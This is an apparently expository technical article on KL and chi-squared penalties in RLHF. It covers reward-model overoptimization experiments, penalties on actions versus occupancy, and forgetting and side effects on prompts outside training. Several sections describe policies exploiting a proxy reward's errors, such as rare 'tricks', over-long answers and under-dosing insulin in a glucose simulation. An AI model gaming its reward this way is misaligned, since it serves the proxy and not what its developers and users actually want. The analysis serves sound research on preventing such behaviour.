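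A chi-squared penalty also prevents the objective from growing without limit. If D is the chi-squared divergence, a policy can gain at most √(Var(X)·D) − β·D over the reference, which is at most Var(X)/(4β). In the example, this bound is 0.19 at β = 1, whereas the KL objective has no maximum at any β.

A chi-squared penalty also fails when the errors have infinite variance. If the tail is x^(−1.5), the same construction with c = 10 and a threshold of one million raises the mean by about 30 with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, and higher thresholds make the divergence even smaller.

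### A guarantee that KL lacks

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use the same inequality to determine how far a policy can move before its reward model becomes unreliable. Their reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons between the reference's responses. If its root-mean-square error is ε under the reference, its average error under another policy is at most ε·√(1 + χ²). Chi-squared therefore measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy, which KL does not.

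From this they prove a single-policy concentrability guarantee. With enough comparisons and a suitable β, training produces a policy nearly as good as any chosen competitor, and the number required depends on how well the data cover that competitor. The reference is always well covered, so the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference. For KL-based methods, the number of comparisons required can instead depend on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimum and that the comparisons follow a standard model of human preference.

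They give an example in which a KL penalty fails even though all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model is trained on 1,000 comparisons. The reference model gives half its probability to a safe response worth 0.5, 0.05 per cent to a good response worth 1, and 0.05 per cent to a bad response worth 0. Its other responses are also worth 0. About one such dataset in seven contains neither the good response nor the bad one. The reward model may then swap their rewards, since the data fit either assignment equally well.

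The table gives the true quality of the best policy under such a mistaken reward model; the reference's is 0.25. Huang and colleagues' penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence.

| β | True quality, KL penalty | True quality, KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

At β = 0.05, the policy trained with the KL penalty gives the bad response 96 per cent of the time, while the policy trained with the combined penalty gives it 0.5 per cent of the time. At β = 0.15, the KL penalty does slightly better than the combined penalty because it allows a larger shift towards the safe response, which the reward model scores correctly. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which the KL penalty doesn't work well at any β.

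The combined penalty is stricter because it limits how much a response's probability can grow to a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards, instead of the exp(R/β) allowed by KL alone. At β = 0.04, the probability of the one-in-a-billion trick rises to only about 23 in a billion under the combined penalty, compared with 98.6 per cent under KL alone. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because chi-squared alone can set some responses' probabilities to exactly zero.

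They tested the idea by training Pythia-1b, a model with about one billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared their method with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for π* to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, combined penalty |
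|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform within the margin of error of each other. The combined penalty mainly protects against a β that is too small or a run that is too long. This protection is partial, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell from 56.5 to 48.0 per cent over four passes. Comparing the methods at equal β also favours the combined penalty when β is too small, because the combined penalty adds chi-squared to the KL term and so constrains the policy more.

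### Penalties on actions and on states

For an agent that acts over many steps, developers must also choose what the penalty compares. A penalty on action probabilities compares what the policy and the reference would do in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for also comparing the situations the two reach, using the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time.

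Suppose an agent starts in a safe state and has a small chance at each step of leaving it permanently. This chance is 0.01 per cent under the reference model, and training raises it to 0.1 per cent. The chance of having left within 1,000 steps then rises from 9.5 per cent to 63 per cent. The KL divergence between action probabilities averages less than 0.001 nats per step, so the change adds very little to a penalty on this average.

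Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any such penalty on average action divergence, there is a task in which a policy improves its penalised score while its true reward falls below the reference's. The averaging matters because a penalty on the total KL divergence would limit how far the states can change. In the example, the total over all 1,000 steps is 0.89 nats, slightly more than the 0.87 nats between the two distributions of final states. But a penalty on the total would also discourage harmless changes in action that lead to the same states.

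Their positive result applies the chi-squared inequality to occupancy measures. They assume that proxy reward U and true utility V have a correlation of r > 0 under the reference, and they measure each in its own standard deviations. The part of the proxy that the true utility doesn't explain then has a variance of 1 − r², which gives

gain in V ≥ (1/r)·(gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If training maximises the right-hand side, the true utility can't fall below the reference's, because the right-hand side is zero for the reference. But it may not rise either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the right-hand side can't exceed zero.

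They tested the penalties in four simulated tasks and one language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the penalty coefficient that worked best in each case. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
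| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In the glucose task, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time and stay close to the reference's actions while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions did not improve on the reference, but both occupancy penalties improved on it greatly. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered much less than switching from actions to occupancy. It made a large difference only in the tomato task, and only for occupancy penalties.

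The language model writes one response to each prompt, so comparing responses is equivalent to comparing occupancy. The chi-squared penalty scored 0.13 higher than the KL penalty, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, so the result doesn't show that people would notice a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

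### What a stricter penalty costs

A penalty that makes it harder for training to amplify rare mistakes also makes it harder to amplify rare successes. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.04, the optimal model under a KL penalty solves it almost every time, but the optimal model under Huang and colleagues' combined penalty solves it only 2.3 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent requires lowering β to about 0.0011.

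A developer can allow for this by choosing a smaller β, and the combined penalty leaves far more room for error in that choice. With the KL penalty, the optimum solves the problem 90 per cent of the time at β = 0.11, but the one-in-a-billion trick takes over below β = 0.048, little more than a factor of two lower. With the combined penalty, β could fall from 0.0011 to about two billionths before the trick took over. This agrees with both teams' experiments, in which chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

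The stricter penalty is also harder to estimate. In the x⁻³ example with a threshold of 1,000, nearly all the chi-squared divergence comes from the 1 per cent of responses above the threshold, each of them ten million times as likely as under the reference. A batch of 64 responses has a 53 per cent chance of containing none of these, and the estimate is then close to zero. A single one raises it to about 160,000. Penalising occupancy adds another source of error, because Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ.

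Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use a KL penalty as of 2026. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes KL as not robust enough and develops exploration strategies for a broad family of divergences that includes KL.

Improving the reward model can also make distance from the reference less dangerous. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary model moved far from the reference and performed badly. The policy trained on the pessimistic model also had a large KL divergence, but it performed well, and better than one trained the same way with a penalty. A strict penalty on distance would have ruled out both policies.

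## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

A direct test is to train the same model several times, changing only the penalty strength β, and plot the KL divergence from a fixed reference against training steps. If the penalty holds the model near its base, each curve should level off, at a lower value when β is larger. If the penalty only slows the model's departure, every curve should keep rising.

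### What the curves should look like

In the idealised run described earlier, if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the policy's KL divergence from the reference at time t is exactly σ²s²/2. Here s = (1 − exp(−βt))/β is how far training has tilted the policy by time t. The table uses σ = 1.

| Training time t | KL, no penalty | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.5 |
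|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 200 | 37 | 2.0 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 50 | 2.0 |

Without a penalty, KL grows as the square of training time. With a penalty, KL grows the same way at first, then levels off at σ²/(2β²), so halving β quadruples the final KL and doubles the time needed to approach it. If runs with β = 0.5 and β = 0.1 both ended at t = 20, KL would have been flat for half of the first run but would still be rising towards its limit in the second. A KL curve that is still rising under a weak penalty could therefore mean either that the penalty will hold the model near its base or that it only slows the model's departure.

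The early part of a KL curve also helps distinguish a steady push on the policy from random movement caused by sampling noise. While the changes are small, KL grows with the square of how far the policy's log-probabilities have moved. A steady push moves them in proportion to time, so KL grows with the square of time, as in the table. Random movement spreads only as the square root of time, so KL would grow in proportion to time.

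### A reward model in place of people

Most later work on this question builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring overoptimization takes a very large number of quality judgments, and human judgments are expensive. The experiment therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the true utility.

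Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then took GPT-3 models that had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions, and used PPO to train them to maximise a proxy's score. They recorded the gold score during this training.

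Most of these runs had no KL penalty. The gold score first rose with KL, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = √KL · (a − b·log √KL)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) The constant a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b was smaller for larger proxies. A policy trained against a larger proxy could therefore move further from its starting point before its gold score began to fall. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL.

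Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. They had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

### The same curve, ended earlier

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. KL rose throughout training at weaker penalties and levelled off at stronger ones. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, as the idealised run predicts for a steady push. The plateaus are direct evidence for bounded tilt at the stronger penalties. KL might also have levelled off at the weaker penalties, at a higher value, if the runs had been longer.

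The gold score levelled off earlier with a penalty, but policies at the same KL had the same gold score with or without one. Gao and colleagues liken the penalty's effect to early stopping. The idealised derivation predicts the same result.

In this experiment, the penalty determined where on the curve the run ended but didn't raise the highest gold score a policy could reach. A poorly chosen β could leave the policy well past the peak. In the idealised case, the final √KL is σ/(β√2), so halving β doubles it, and the fitted curve then gives a rough estimate of the effect on the gold score.

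| β compared with the best value | Final gold score as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 2.7 times as large | 74% |
| Twice as large | 85% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Half as large | 61% |
| 2.7 times smaller | 0% |

At still smaller values of β, the model ends up worse than it started. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they combine a fit to real PPO runs with an idealised end point. Even so, a penalty that is too weak appears to do more harm than one that is too strong by the same factor.

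### A higher proxy score at the same KL

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score at a given KL was higher with the penalty than with early stopping, so the two methods did not produce the same policies.

When the first author announced the paper on a forum under the username leogao, a commenter called this result "pretty shocking" and argued that the two kinds of training must produce different policies that happen to get equal gold scores. If the proxy closely matched the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same KL would mean a higher gold score, and the penalty would do better than early stopping.

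The reply from the paper's side was only a guess. Runs with a higher penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL, and perhaps the extra steps "do something weird". The higher proxy score might then come entirely from further exploiting the proxy's mistakes, and might disappear with a good enough proxy.

The formula for π* suggests another explanation. A tilted optimum has the highest average reward of any policy at the same KL, since a policy with a higher average reward would also score higher on the penalised objective. The idealised run stays on this frontier of reward against KL throughout, but a PPO run can fall below it. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that add to KL without affecting either score. The penalty counteracts such changes, so a penalised run should end up closer to the frontier than an unpenalised one.

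The paper's comparison with best-of-n sampling supports the idea that PPO moves the model further from the original than it needs to. In best-of-n, the model generates n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Even with n = 60,000, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the original model. PPO reached a far larger KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation.

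Wasted KL explains the higher proxy score but not why the gold score didn't rise with it. In these runs, almost all of the additional proxy reward must have been error. Testing a near-perfect proxy would help distinguish the two explanations. If the penalty removes wasted KL, its advantage should remain and also appear in the gold score. If the extra steps only exploit the proxy's mistakes, the advantage should disappear. Gao and colleagues reported the comparison for only one proxy size, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

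Another commenter suggested measuring the KL divergence between an early-stopped policy and a penalised one that had settled at the same distance from the reference model. This would show whether the two had moved in the same direction, but the authors didn't have the data. They said that by "equivalent to early stopping" they meant only that the gold curves overlapped. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes a similar view of the result. Explicit penalties "often don't change much" compared with stopping at a chosen KL, but the higher proxy reward implies that the penalised models did learn a different policy.

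Gao and colleagues were also less confident in the overlap than in their other results. They had seen it in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameter settings. Even the runs without a penalty were restrained, because PPO limits the size of each update. Gao and colleagues note that this limit also slows the growth of KL from the initial model, and that it appears to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty does, though they do not know why.

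### Later experiments with learned rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

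With a single proxy and these noisy labels, a penalty of β = 0.2 was needed to prevent overoptimization, and it significantly lowered the final gold score. If the penalty acts like early stopping, this is probably because a β large enough to prevent any fall in the gold score has the same effect as stopping the run well before the score peaks.

Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus an amount that grew with their disagreement. With either rule, β = 0.01 prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. A safe value of β therefore depends heavily on how easily a policy can exploit the reward, so a value that worked with one reward model may fail with another.

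*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also compared several penalty coefficients. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to the initial policy. Another method, based on which responses the reward model's training data covered, avoided overoptimization at larger KL. On this account, a single limit on distance poorly matches the region where a reward model is reliable, because the training data may cover some distant responses well and miss some nearby ones.

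Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though the policy may need more steps to reach that KL. In Gao and colleagues' runs, penalised policies did need more steps, but the penalty did not reduce overoptimization. At a given KL, penalised policies had the same gold score as unpenalised ones and a larger gap between proxy and gold scores.

In the PPO experiments of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), a penalty above a certain strength dominated late in training and stopped the reward from growing. This is how a penalised run should behave as it nears its limit. But a penalty of 0.5 could also make training collapse. The formula for π* doesn't predict this, because a strong enough penalty should leave the model almost unchanged. The collapse therefore suggests that the optimisation itself failed.

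### Experiments with verifiable rewards

Many recent experiments use automatic checks and much weaker penalties. *iGRPO* (2026) tried values of β from 0 to 0.001, found only marginal differences, and recommends omitting the penalty to simplify training. This result provides little evidence about whether a penalty can hold a model near its base, because such weak penalties cancel almost none of the reward's push in the idealised run.

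Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, always using the initial model as the reference. They also computed the penalty in two ways, as the log-ratio log(π/π0) and as the estimate w − 1 − log w, where w = π0/π, and tried each one in the reward and directly in the loss.

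When the log-ratio is in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages zero, so changing β should make no difference on average. Stable runs did give results similar to those without a penalty. In other runs, the added noise seems to have made training unstable, and Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1.

Putting w − 1 − log w in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at all four values of β. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance. A short calculation shows how harmful the bias can be. If we treat the response as a single choice, the average gradient of this "penalty" is the gradient of

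KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π)

When the policy is close to the reference, the two divergences nearly cancel, so there is hardly any penalty. Further away, the second term grows without limit as the policy stops giving responses that the reference often gives. Training then lowers the penalty by moving the policy away from the reference, and a larger β strengthens this effect.

Training was stable with the other two versions, which put the log-ratio in the reward or w − 1 − log w in the loss. Both gave higher accuracy at lower β. Of the four versions, only the log-ratio in the reward has a gradient that is correct on average. At β = 0.05, after 250 steps, Qwen's accuracy with this version was higher than with the other stable version, in relative terms, by about 6 per cent on mathematics and about 19 per cent on science questions outside the training subject.

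These results show that one or two lines of code can determine whether a β of 0.1 penalizes departure from the reference model, applies no penalty, or pushes the model away from the reference. The results leave open where KL would have settled, since accuracy can level off once a model has learned what it can from the training problems.

The penalty had a clearer benefit when the responses came from a copy of the model that was several updates old, which large training systems often use to save time. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way for up to 350 steps with β = 0.005, on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either of the two versions that had worked before. The benefit probably came from steadier updates, because such a small β only very loosely limits how far the policy can eventually move.

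Some recent papers do plot KL against steps. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which changes how GRPO assigns credit to individual tokens, describes KL from the reference as "quite stable" over training. It reports that limiting how strongly the algorithm pushed down bad responses was crucial to preventing KL from exploding, so the penalty may have contributed little to the stability. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), KL fluctuated after responses reached their maximum length of 2,048 tokens, then stabilized. The responses also became shorter and then levelled off in length, which can flatten KL too, since log-ratios add up over tokens.

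Both plots show a plateau, but neither compares different values of β. With 0/1 rewards, KL can level off even without a penalty once most answers are correct. To show that the penalty sets the level, an experiment would need to find lower plateaus at higher β. Gao and colleagues' runs are older but more informative for this reason. Longer runs such as those in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replace the reference, so KL from the current reference returns to zero each time.

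### A penalty against the latest policy

A model may need the KL penalty to learn, even if the penalty doesn't hold it near its starting point. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to reverse sequences of 7 to 10 binary tokens. The model earned a reward only if the entire sequence was correct, so an untrained model would almost never earn one by chance. The table shows the percentage of sequences with a mistake after training with GRPO.

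| Sequence length | β = 0.04 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Without the penalty, the error increased during training. But the penalty's reference was the policy that had just generated the current batch of responses. The models started from random weights, so there was no base model worth staying near. The algorithm made several passes over each batch, and the penalty kept the policy from moving too far from that reference during those passes. Because it limited movement on each batch, like the step limit in PPO, its success is not evidence that a penalty against a fixed reference limits total movement.

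Kaddour's own method includes such a penalty, and a coefficient η sets its strength. For each group of sampled responses, the method calculates the tilted optimum relative to the latest policy, with η in place of β, and trains the policy to match it. The next round starts from the updated policy. Kaddour varied η by a factor of 16 in an easier version of the reversal task, with ten-token sequences.

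| η | Steps to reach 1% error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 96 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 260 | 0.8% |

Learning was almost four times slower with the strongest penalty than with the fastest setting, but the final error was about the same. This is consistent with the penalty only slowing the policy's drift. The policy keeps drifting because the reference moves, which lets small changes accumulate from round to round. A larger η makes each change smaller, so the policy needs more rounds to move the same distance.

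### Continued training from the best checkpoint

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested the penalty at a stage of training where it would be especially useful. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems used for validation, peaked at about 37 per cent around step 140 and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference and trying four values of β.

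With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, validation accuracy improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1, it stayed stable but didn't improve. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary penalties only delay the decline, and that a penalty strong enough to prevent it also prevents improvement. They note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001.

A delayed decline could equally reflect slowed drift or a slow approach to a fixed optimum that does worse on the validation problems. Huang and colleagues report KL at only one point, after 100 further steps, so it is unclear whether the policy was settling down. They also chose the starting checkpoint for its high score on the same validation problems, so some of the first drop could be chance. Chance wouldn't explain why accuracy held steady at β = 1 but kept declining at lower values.

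The lack of progress at β = 1 doesn't follow directly from the formula for π* either. With a raw reward of 0 or 1, the optimum at β = 1 would raise the success rate on a problem from 50 to 73 per cent, and GRPO's normalisation would usually allow a larger increase. The model could therefore have improved on the training problems, but the improvement may have been too slow or may not have carried over to new problems.

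Huang and colleagues measured divergence in both directions. As β increased, KL(π‖π0) fell sharply, while KL(π0‖π), which is large when the policy rarely produces responses that are common under the reference, fell much less. They attribute this to the penalty, which rises little when a policy drops many of the reference's solutions.

This explanation doesn't quite fit their main runs, which put w − 1 − log w in the loss. On average, that term's gradient is already the gradient of the other divergence, KL(π0‖π), applied token by token. A second set of runs used a term with the correct gradient for KL(π‖π0), and validation accuracy showed the same pattern. Sampling may be the more important problem, since neither version can directly restore a solution that the policy has almost stopped producing.

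The proposed remedy, ARMOR, supports this interpretation. It adds a correct response from the reference model to each group of training responses, so the policy keeps seeing solutions it might otherwise lose. It also replaces the KL penalty with an objective that treats the policy and the reference as a mixture. Training with only the added responses was stable but reached a lower peak. With only the mixture objective, accuracy eventually collapsed. With both, AIME24 accuracy rose from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent over 200 further steps. Replacing the reference from time to time helped further.

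They also tried resuming training with the original base model as the reference, and performance deteriorated rapidly. The idealised run suggests a possible reason. Unpenalised training may already have moved the policy past the optimum for the new penalty, so turning the penalty on would make the policy retrace its path towards the base model and lose some of what it had learned.

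## What happens on prompts the penalty never sees

The experiments so far mostly tested policies on the kind of prompt they had trained on. A deployed model also answers many other prompts, and the KL penalty never measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on those.

### An average over training prompts

The penalty is averaged only over the policy's responses to training prompts. The formula for the tilted optimum π* also applies to each prompt separately, so equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities from the base model only if they answer the same prompt. The objective includes no reward or penalty for prompts outside the dataset, so the policy's behavior on them doesn't affect it.

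A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a response more likely on one prompt also changes the responses to others. The penalty limits these side effects only indirectly, by limiting how far the policy moves on the training prompts.

Suppose there is one training prompt, on which the reference gives the rewarded response 10 per cent of the time. On another prompt, the reference gives a harmful response one time in a million. Suppose also that, through the shared weights, training raises the harmful response's log-odds by half as much as the rewarded response's. With a reward of 0 or 1, π* raises the rewarded response's log-odds by 1/β, so the harmful response's log-odds rise by 1/(2β).

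| β | Rewarded response, training prompt | KL(π‖π0), training prompt | KL(π0‖π), training prompt | Harmful response, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.96 | 2.3 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 6.7 | 0.015% |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | 2.30 | 20.2 | 21% |
| 0.03 | almost 100% | 2.30 | 27.7 | 95% |

As β falls from 0.1 to 0.03, the penalized divergence stays at 2.30 nats, while the harmful response goes from very rare to nearly certain. A developer who tracked only the reward and KL(π‖π0) on the training prompt would see almost no difference between these models. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), keeps growing because it depends on how little probability the policy leaves on its other responses.

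The penalty still limits how far the harmful response's log-odds rise here. Without it, they would rise for as long as training continued. But the limit depends on how strongly the weights connect the two prompts, which nobody knows in advance.

Harmless training data can have harmful side effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on responses that were appropriate in their own context, then testing the models where the same behaviour would be inappropriate. Misaligned responses to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 per cent. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent. So even a reward that is correct on every training prompt may not prevent bad changes on other prompts.

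### InstructGPT and the lost benchmark scores

OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It used PPO on prompts from its customers, with a reward model and a KL penalty against a supervised model. People preferred the results, but scores fell on several public benchmarks that had little in common with the customers' prompts.

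The researchers then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates and added a term to the objective that rewards the model for giving this text a high probability. This helps the model keep predicting general text well while also being a good assistant. The table compares the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty and pretraining text |
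|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

They also tested whether a stronger penalty could restore the benchmark scores without pretraining text. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the default. The reference in these runs was the original GPT-3, so the penalty pulled the policy towards a model with better scores. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results. With enough pretraining text, by contrast, the model recovered its scores on both benchmarks with little loss of reward.

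Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data were critical. A penalty on customer prompts can pull the model back towards GPT-3's answers to customers without restoring its ability to answer questions about a passage. Noise may also have contributed, because the algorithm estimates the penalty from samples, and multiplying that estimate by 2.0 also multiplies its random error.

Mixing in pretraining text did not stop the losses permanently either. In a test with three random seeds, Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with this text for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below them. This looks like slowed drift on prompts outside the training set, but even the longer run was too short to show whether the decline would have levelled off.

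### Does KL on the new task predict forgetting?

Later work suggests that distance on the training prompts does carry information about other prompts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

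The models trained by reinforcement learning learned the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, even though their training had no KL penalty. The supervised models lost much more for the same improvement, especially on mathematics. When a penalised run preserves old abilities, the penalty may therefore be only a small part of the reason.

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on two image tasks, then continued training on only one. In that task, the network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could succeed equally well. They tested forgetting on the other task, recognising items of clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explained, for several measurements. All the divergences were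 measured on the new task.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

KL(π0‖π) was the best predictor, although KL(π‖π0), the usual penalty, did nearly as well. In the two-prompt example, only KL(π0‖π) kept growing once the policy almost always succeeded, which suggests one reason for the difference.

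Shenfeld and colleagues also changed KL directly, because a correlation doesn't show that reducing KL reduces forgetting. They calculated the labels that solve the parity task with the smallest divergence from the original network and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it, at least in a small network.

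They attribute the low KL of reinforcement learning to training on responses sampled from the policy itself. Each update reweights responses the policy already gives, whereas supervised answers may come from a very different model. Two other methods tested on the chemistry questions support this. Training only on the policy's own correct responses gave results like those of GRPO, while training on other models' correct and incorrect responses behaved like supervised training.

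They also prove that, with 0/1 rewards, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the successful policy closest to the starting model, which is also the policy that π* approaches as β shrinks to zero. But the proof assumes that each round fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly, and that the available policies form a mathematically convenient family, which they acknowledge is generally not true of neural networks. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO, which follows small gradient steps, the most common correct method instead displaces the others.

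The relation is weaker in language models. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, R² fell to 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their measurements. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π0‖π) and lost performance across several models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. GRPO had both lower KL and less forgetting than supervised training, but between two kinds of supervised training, the one with higher KL did not always forget more. The correlation may be weak partly because KL was estimated on only 100 examples.

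*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why penalised reinforcement learning should forget less. It models outputs as two clusters, one for old behaviour and one for new. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes the old cluster, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs it. However, the reinforcement learning target in this model explicitly includes the old behaviour. A penalty measured only on new prompts provides no such target for old prompts, so the result doesn't cover the losses in InstructGPT.

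### Similar outputs, different internals

Two networks can give the same responses to the training prompts but compute them differently. They may then respond differently to other prompts, and a penalty on outputs to the training prompts can't detect this.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for changes outside the new task by feeding random Wikipedia paragraphs to models with similar accuracy on that task. They compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the base model, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and supervised training scored 0.56. In this comparison, reinforcement learning had the lower KL and also preserved more of the base model's internal structure.

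*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case where output KL would have wrongly ranked two models by how much they forgot. The model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger output KL than the supervised model, yet it kept more of its performance on earlier tasks. It also kept more of the original circuit, the set of attention heads that carries out a task. Supervised training reorganised the model's internals more once the model had learned the new task well.

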